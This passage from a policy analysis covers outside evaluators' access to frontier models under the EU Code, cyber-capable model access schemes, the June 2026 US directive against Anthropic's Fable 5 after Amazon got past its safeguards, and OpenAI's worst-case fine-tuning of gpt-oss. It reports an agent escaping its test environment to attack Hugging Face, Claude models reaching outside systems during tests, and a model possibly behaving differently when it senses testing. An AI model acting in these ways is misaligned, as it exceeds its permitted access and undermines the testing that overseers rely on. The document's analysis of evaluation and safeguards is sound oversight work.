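The last row gives Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of how the access levels match the Code, not the Commission's. The Code itself has no numbered access levels. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 best practice partly because several companies already let outsiders prompt models before release. The Code requires companies to share helpful-only versions and chains of thought after release, so they reason that evaluators should probably get both before release too.

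Charnock and colleagues base their case for AL2 on examples from different companies and years. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let AISI and its US counterpart test several versions of their safety filters, and have shared details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Each part of AL2 therefore looks feasible, but these examples don't show that any evaluator has received all the parts at once. For AL3, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

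AL1 may apply to fewer models than the table suggests. A minor update that adds no material risk may count as similarly safe, and the Code then requires no outside evaluation. A model that adds risk may need state-of-the-art methods, according to the recital. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and warn that even state-of-the-art methods may not always be enough to comply with it. They think frontier companies could provide AL2 now.

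### How long evaluators get

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week, a quarter of that time, to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the first model before the Code's publication and the second almost three months after it. A week doesn't necessarily break the Code, because the 20 days is only an example.

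In a week, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try well-known ways of getting past a model's refusals. They usually can't design new tests, build software that lets the model use tools properly, or rerun a test that failed because of a bug. These limits tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

The tests of Sonnet 4.5 also show why evaluators need good information. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was concerned that the model's low deception rates might partly reflect an awareness of being tested. Full reports of Anthropic's internal tests might have helped Apollo judge this.

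Deeper access can partly compensate for having less time, since output probabilities reduce the number of attempts a measurement needs. But an evaluator looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, may never find it through prompts, even with ample time and the full training data.

A drawback of a longer test is that the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 days, so the evaluators' results may not apply to the version it releases. The evaluators could repeat the most important tests on the final version, but that would be more work for both sides.

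Access had begun to improve by January 2026. Some evaluators got more time and could see the chain of thought, but information was still limited. In one evaluation, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. Charnock and colleagues relied on public reports, so they may have missed access that companies kept private. Their survey does not cover models released later in 2026.

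### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by developers. It can request documents and other information under Article 91. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

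Article 92 allows the Commission to request access for such an evaluation through an API or other technical means, including source code. Google's 2021 argument that there were always better options than source code therefore did not prevail. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

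The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation. Mätzler adds that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

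In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the requests covered external evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

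Those requests concerned incidents during safety tests. In July, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems.

Some legal experts argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't cover the testing phase, but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission might have to wait until a developer puts a model on the market before examining it, even when a test has already gone badly wrong.

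By mid-October, the Commission had requested information but had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. It was also preparing to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments and in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations.

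Staffing may limit how many models the Commission can examine. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They recommended copying the UK's AISI, which recruits technical specialists directly and pays them much more than government normally does.

### Leaks, staff time and delays

Companies have reason to worry that evaluators will leak what they learn, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

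Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and suggest precautions that other industries already use. A developer could require confidentiality agreements, give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, show them only the files they need, and record what they open. For the most sensitive material, it could screen evaluators and supervise them in a document room at its offices. Remote execution and secure enclaves could protect the model's weights.

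Each precaution also takes staff time, another of the developers' objections. A company could reduce the burden by appointing one person to coordinate an evaluation, or by following a shared standard instead of negotiating new terms every time. That would cut meetings and paperwork, but engineers would still have to build the interface, fix bugs and answer technical questions.

Four weeks of testing can also delay a release while competitors go ahead with theirs. If all the main developers followed the same minimum, none would fall far behind the others. The Code could help, since most of the best-known Western developers have signed it, but companies that haven't signed might still release models faster.

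Precautions from other industries, such as the expiring accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements that banks use with auditors, should work well for documents that AI companies share with evaluators. They work less well for the model itself. A helpful-only model might write malicious code for an evaluator, so the developer also needs to monitor what evaluators do with it. But close monitoring could reveal the test questions that the Code is meant to protect.

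Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, and suggest that the benefits of wider access might therefore outweigh the drawbacks. But volunteering shows only that companies thought the access they chose to give was worthwhile, and is little evidence of whether they would gain from sharing gradients or full test reports.

Other industries can also punish auditors who break the rules. An accountant who leaks a client's secrets may lose the right to practise, but AI evaluators have no comparable licence. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If evaluators had a recognised qualification that they could lose, developers would have more reason to trust people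 they had not vetted themselves.

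## Approved-customer access to cyber-capable models in 2026

The EU Code gives outside evaluators better access because they test models for risks. During 2026, customers who only wanted to use the strongest models also began to need approval, mainly for computer security work. OpenAI and Anthropic chose these customers at first, and the US government took part from June.

Attackers and defenders often need the same help from a model. A bank might ask a model to find weaknesses in its payment software so that engineers can repair them, and a criminal with a copy of the software could make the same request. OpenAI made this point in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched its approval scheme, and admitted that restrictions aimed at preventing harm had hindered good-faith work. A developer who can't tell the purpose of a request from its content can check who is making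 it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the scheme on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability, a level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model.

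Security professionals could run into these safeguards during ordinary work. The scheme let them avoid some of the friction by verifying their identity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

OpenAI soon added more tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work. It refused fewer legitimate requests than the standard model and could help with binary reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. An analyst might use this to check whether an email attachment contains a virus. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

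*GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes four levels of customer access as of May. Ordinary users needed no verification. To get a version of GPT-5.5 that refused defensive work less often, individuals could verify their identity online and organisations could apply through an OpenAI representative. Only researchers whom OpenAI had invited and approved could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model.

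### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to a whole model instead of to some of its answers. In early April, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The other organisations built or maintained critical software.

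Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months. This is a good sign that the model was useful to defenders, although the count doesn't show how many of the flaws a publicly available model would have found. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's requirements.

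A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic opened most of the model's abilities to the public. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked a wide range of security requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

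Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

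PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the vetting period as up to a month before public release. The order instead places vetting before the release to trusted partners, and sets no length for the partners' early access. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, the partners might get it on 1 October, and the public might not get it until November or later.

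The order also leaves the choice of partners vague. Their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for judging applicants. Another part directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital might therefore hope to qualify, but the order doesn't specify what it would have to show or how it could challenge a refusal.

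Participation is voluntary, and the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the government used a different power to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, told officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

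An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive, which a US official later attributed to the Commerce Department. Export controls normally limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called this use of them the first of its kind.

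The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

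The condition did not fit the stated problem very well. A US citizen could use Amazon's technique as easily as anyone else, while a British hospital's security team had to stop using the model even if it had never tried to get around a safeguard.

The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

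By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. However, the new classifier also caused Fable 5 to flag more harmless requests during routine programming. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about ways around those safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for government tests.

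The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see how any weakness in the old ones justified shutting the model down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald. Neither he nor Anthropic explained what approval had required, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier would have been enough without the promises.

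### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problem to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers too strict, so a bypass is not necessarily dangerous. The classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could be for attack or defence, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work inside the margin.

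Many security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. An open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, argued that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. The letter had 76 signatures by the following Monday, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

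Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, distinguished between finding a flaw and carrying out a whole attack. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the two Mythos models could turn demonstrations like these into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and ask it to find every security bug.

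The government's supporters also had a reasonable argument. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could in principle expose abilities that Haiku 4.5 doesn't have. Amazon had found a bypass within days of release, and officials couldn't know what others would find. An official said the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated.

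Some critics also overstated their case. The open letter said that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, but Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model, which is why it restricts access. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that Amazon's technique had not unlocked those abilities, though most of the published tests are Anthropic's own.

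Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

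Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the last, since it seems to have involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The scale alone therefore wouldn't have settled the argument, because officials and Anthropic could still have disagreed about how much weight each question deserved.

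### GPT-5.6 Sol's government-approved preview

OpenAI used a different arrangement for its next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, it began previewing Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. At the officials' request, it limited the preview to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

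Press reports describe a larger role for the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, also citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI's wording could mean either that officials approved each participant or that OpenAI only told them who was taking part.

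OpenAI had not placed Sol in its highest risk category. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for ways around its safeguards. It still considered a phased release sensible, because tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

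The framework in the executive order was not due for another five weeks, so officials were choosing partners before they had finished the selection rules. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent because the process kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the best route to a wider release.

OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had said it would do so within weeks, but had set no test that the models or the preview had to pass first.

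### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI went back to restricting particular abilities with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* describes it as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a level Sol had not reached. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Customers who want those abilities apply through Daybreak, the new name for Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as checking code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. By late November 2026, OpenAI offered the following access:

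| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
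| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

The newest general models have the strictest terms. A malware analyst with Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same answers as everyone else from GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher without an exemption can't use the most permissive models, however good their record.

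Anthropic has moved from choosing partners towards accepting applications. Security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for advanced abilities on several models, including Mythos 5.2, and biologists have a similar programme. Customers without approval can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on one test of scientific research tasks. This suggests that most customers lose very little from the restriction outside security and biology, though the evidence is a single test reported by Anthropic itself.

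### Proving identity and purpose

Individuals seeking OpenAI's approval must be at least 18 and pass an identity check that includes a government ID. Since 1 September, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Someone who stole an approved researcher's password could not log in without the device. Members who don't set up a passkey return to standard access.

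An organisation's administrator submits its application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI considers the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Approved access takes effect only after an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user must also turn it on before making a request. Organisations with access to GPT-6 Cyber can use it through the API only from approved internet addresses. If they have Zero Data Retention, they must also set up Private Safety Processing, which checks for risks across several interactions. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse.

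These checks are much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend to do. An applicant can describe honest work and later ask for help with a break-in. Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but a piece of code doesn't show who owns it. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse. Verifying names still helps somewhat, because a person OpenAI bans can't easily return under another name, and investigators know whom to look for.

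### Which access modes the schemes covered

Nearly all these conditions applied to people who prompted a model through an app, a programming tool or an API. OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from building their special access into products for other people. A security company can use this access to examine its own network, but can't sell a scanning service that runs on it. If it could, OpenAI would depend on the company, and on identifiers for each end user, to know who was using the model. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

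The June directive affected product integration much more abruptly. Customers also used Fable 5 through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so any product that depended on the model lost access to it the same evening.

Neither OpenAI's terms for Daybreak nor Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 offers customers fine-tuning or access to the model's internals. OpenAI itself fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber and gave customers only the finished model. This limit is sensible because even Red customers still meet some refusals, which a customer able to retrain the model might remove.

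Government testers may get more access than approved customers. The executive order provides for government "access" to covered models but doesn't specify what kind. Anthropic has promised officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, which is more than customers get, but it has not said whether this includes activations or weights.

### Who gets to decide

Approval schemes let a few companies and officials decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Those companies and officials could favour allies or punish critics, and the people they turn down may have no way to challenge the decision. Shevlane responded to this concern that hosting a model at least makes collective control possible, because a neutral body or a government can set rules for access. A government did intervene in 2026, so the year is a useful test of his argument.

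| Restriction | Condition for access | Who set it | Who judged it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, from February | Verified identity and a defensive purpose | OpenAI | OpenAI | Still in force as Daybreak |
| Mythos Preview, from April | Membership of Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic | Still in force for later Mythos models, now with applications |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | No foreign nationals | Commerce Department | US government | A new classifier, promises to the government and official approval by 30 June |
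| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | A place on the list of trusted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI and the government; reports differ on their roles | Public release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities, from September | Approval for Daybreak Red | OpenAI | OpenAI | Still in force |

Shevlane was right that hosting makes outside control possible, since the government had Fable 5 taken offline within hours. But hosting also let officials cut off hundreds of millions of people from the model over a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

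The government also exercised this control without public rules. The directive did not explain its national security concern in any detail, and officials had no published standard for deciding when a bypass justified withdrawing a model or when to restore it. Personal relationships may also have mattered more than they should under a fixed standard. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic chose a co-founder and its head of public policy to lead the talks, to reduce friction with an administration that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had clashed with.

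One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the directive amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk defying the White House. The executive order rules out using its framework as a mandatory licence, but this offers little protection if officials can achieve a similar result with export controls.

Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic would benefit from more predictable rules, but it was also asking for a law that could stop its own releases. Its proposal is close to what Shevlane had in mind, and nothing about the events of June suggests it would be impossible.

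The NSA would have to keep its tests of cyber capability secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners, by contrast, would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. The EU Code already requires developers to publish the criteria they use to assess outside evaluators of released models. With a similar rule for trusted partners, a rural hospital or a foreign bank could at least find out what to change before applying again.

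## Releasing model weights after worst-case testing

Companies that vet customers for cyber-capable models can withdraw access later because they keep the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, build it into products and examine its internals, so the developer has to meet any safety condition before release.

In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for open models, contrasts this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. People were downloading that model's weights more than three million times a month.

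OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets people modify them and sell products built on them. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

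Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not publish these versions. Developers of other open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will retrain it first.

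OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It asked whether such an attacker could raise the model to the High level of OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

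To answer the first question, the researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For the second, they compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the version trained for biology did on four tests.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
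|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly better |

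OpenAI calculated the expert scores in different ways, so they are comparable only within a row. The one-point lead over o3 comes from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. In the model card's results, o3 leads on that test too.

The cybersecurity training made little difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. In simulated attacks on whole networks, no model succeeded without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

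OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI had three outside reviewers assess its method: METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

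SecureBio also tested the retrained model. Across four sets of questions, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

METR's review had a narrower scope. METR (2025) says that OpenAI did not ask it whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and would consider only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight.

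Some of these recommendations made the worst-case testing harder to pass. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training material that more closely resembled a biology test on published lab procedures, which gave the model a better chance of reaching a dangerous score. METR had paid special attention to this test because it was the only one of the four biology tests where o3 had not beaten the experts.

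That detail weakens the comparison with o3. A model can be less capable than o3 and still be close to High, if o3 was close to it. OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High, so outsiders could not measure how close either model was. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. The review therefore gives good reason to trust that OpenAI tried hard to make the model dangerous, but much less reason to trust its threshold for High.

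METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI approve its account before publication. METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

### What a determined attacker might still achieve

The tests show what OpenAI could get the model to do with its mid-2025 methods. An attacker with better data or tools might get it to do more, and the published weights will still be available when those tools arrive. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that they gave the model only basic software tools. Better software might help with the weaknesses that limited the model's performance in cybersecurity, such as losing track of time.

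The attacker also doesn't have to pay for the retraining. METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. OpenAI treated this possibility as out of scope for its tests.

Still, the researchers tried several ways to raise the scores further and gained little. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not help. In cybersecurity, no additional method raised scores by more than four percentage points. Their estimate looks reasonable for a 2025 attacker with the resources they described, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Researchers could repeat the tests on gpt-oss in later years to detect a danger, but doing so would not remove it.

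### Should only added risk count?

The argument for comparing gpt-oss with other open models is that withholding a model prevents harm only if people can't get the same help elsewhere. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one keeps it from hospitals, small firms and researchers without making anyone safer. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than earlier OpenAI releases did because OpenAI would have so little control over the model after release.

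OpenAI also retrained only its own model, gpt-oss. The other three models would probably have scored higher after similar retraining, so the true gap between them and gpt-oss is likely smaller than the measured one. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk in biology. The main evidence against that conclusion is the test on unpublished lab procedures, where even the original gpt-oss did clearly better than the other open models.

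Counting only added risk lets risk accumulate, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores at most two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology. One release raises the best score from 40 to 42, and the next developer compares its model with 42. After ten such releases the best score is 60, although no single release added more than two points.

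The baseline changed even during OpenAI's assessment. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better. Other companies then released the weights of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI found were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The estimated added risk of gpt-oss fell as a result.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. A fixed limit such as High would stop the gradual rise, provided developers kept to it when competitors did not. Developers would have to rely mainly on this limit as models improve, which makes OpenAI's failure to publish its criteria more serious.

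Test scores also don't measure everything a release adds. More people can use a model that runs on one processor than an equally capable model that needs eight. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A developer could publish more capable models safely if the models' safeguards survived retraining. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards by training a model to resist later changes or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Their papers often report that a defence withstands thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. The more durable defences also tend to damage the model, as in the earlier tests on Llama.

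Even a large improvement might not be enough. Several thousand steps of fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that withstands that many steps would barely delay an attacker unless the necessary data were also hard to find.

Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising. Some experiments have produced models that know little about biological weapons and resist thousands of steps of retraining. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well at shaping general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, because attack and defence overlap.

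OpenAI's own data filtering had no clear effect on how well gpt-oss did in biology. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the model's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving, after removing both models' refusals. The two did about equally well in biology.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also look it up. One filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. Only a hosted service can reliably block such requests.

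Few developers report using or testing such protections. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. None of it mentioned training models to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of harmful fine-tuning. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in open models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

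A developer could also release a model in stages, for example by offering it through an API and watching for misuse before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer might deliberately leave fine-tuning data unscreened during this stage to see how people would misuse the model in practice. It could then cancel the release if the results were bad. None of the ten developers reported using staged deployment.

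### Dividing the precautions

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published guidance in 2023 that scales precautions with a model's capability and how its developer releases it. Open models get stricter treatment before release because their developers can do less afterwards. The Partnership's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, suggests that developers hold open models to a higher standard when testing for misuse, and that the tests can include fine-tuning a model to behave as badly as possible. OpenAI did something similar a year later.

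The workshop also looked at what others could do once the weights were public. For example, to reduce nonconsensual sexual images, the developer can screen its training data, a website that hosts models can remove versions designed to make them, and an app maker can add detection and abuse reporting. With a closed model, one company might do most of this. When the work is divided, no single failure removes every protection, but each company may assume that another has dealt with the problem.

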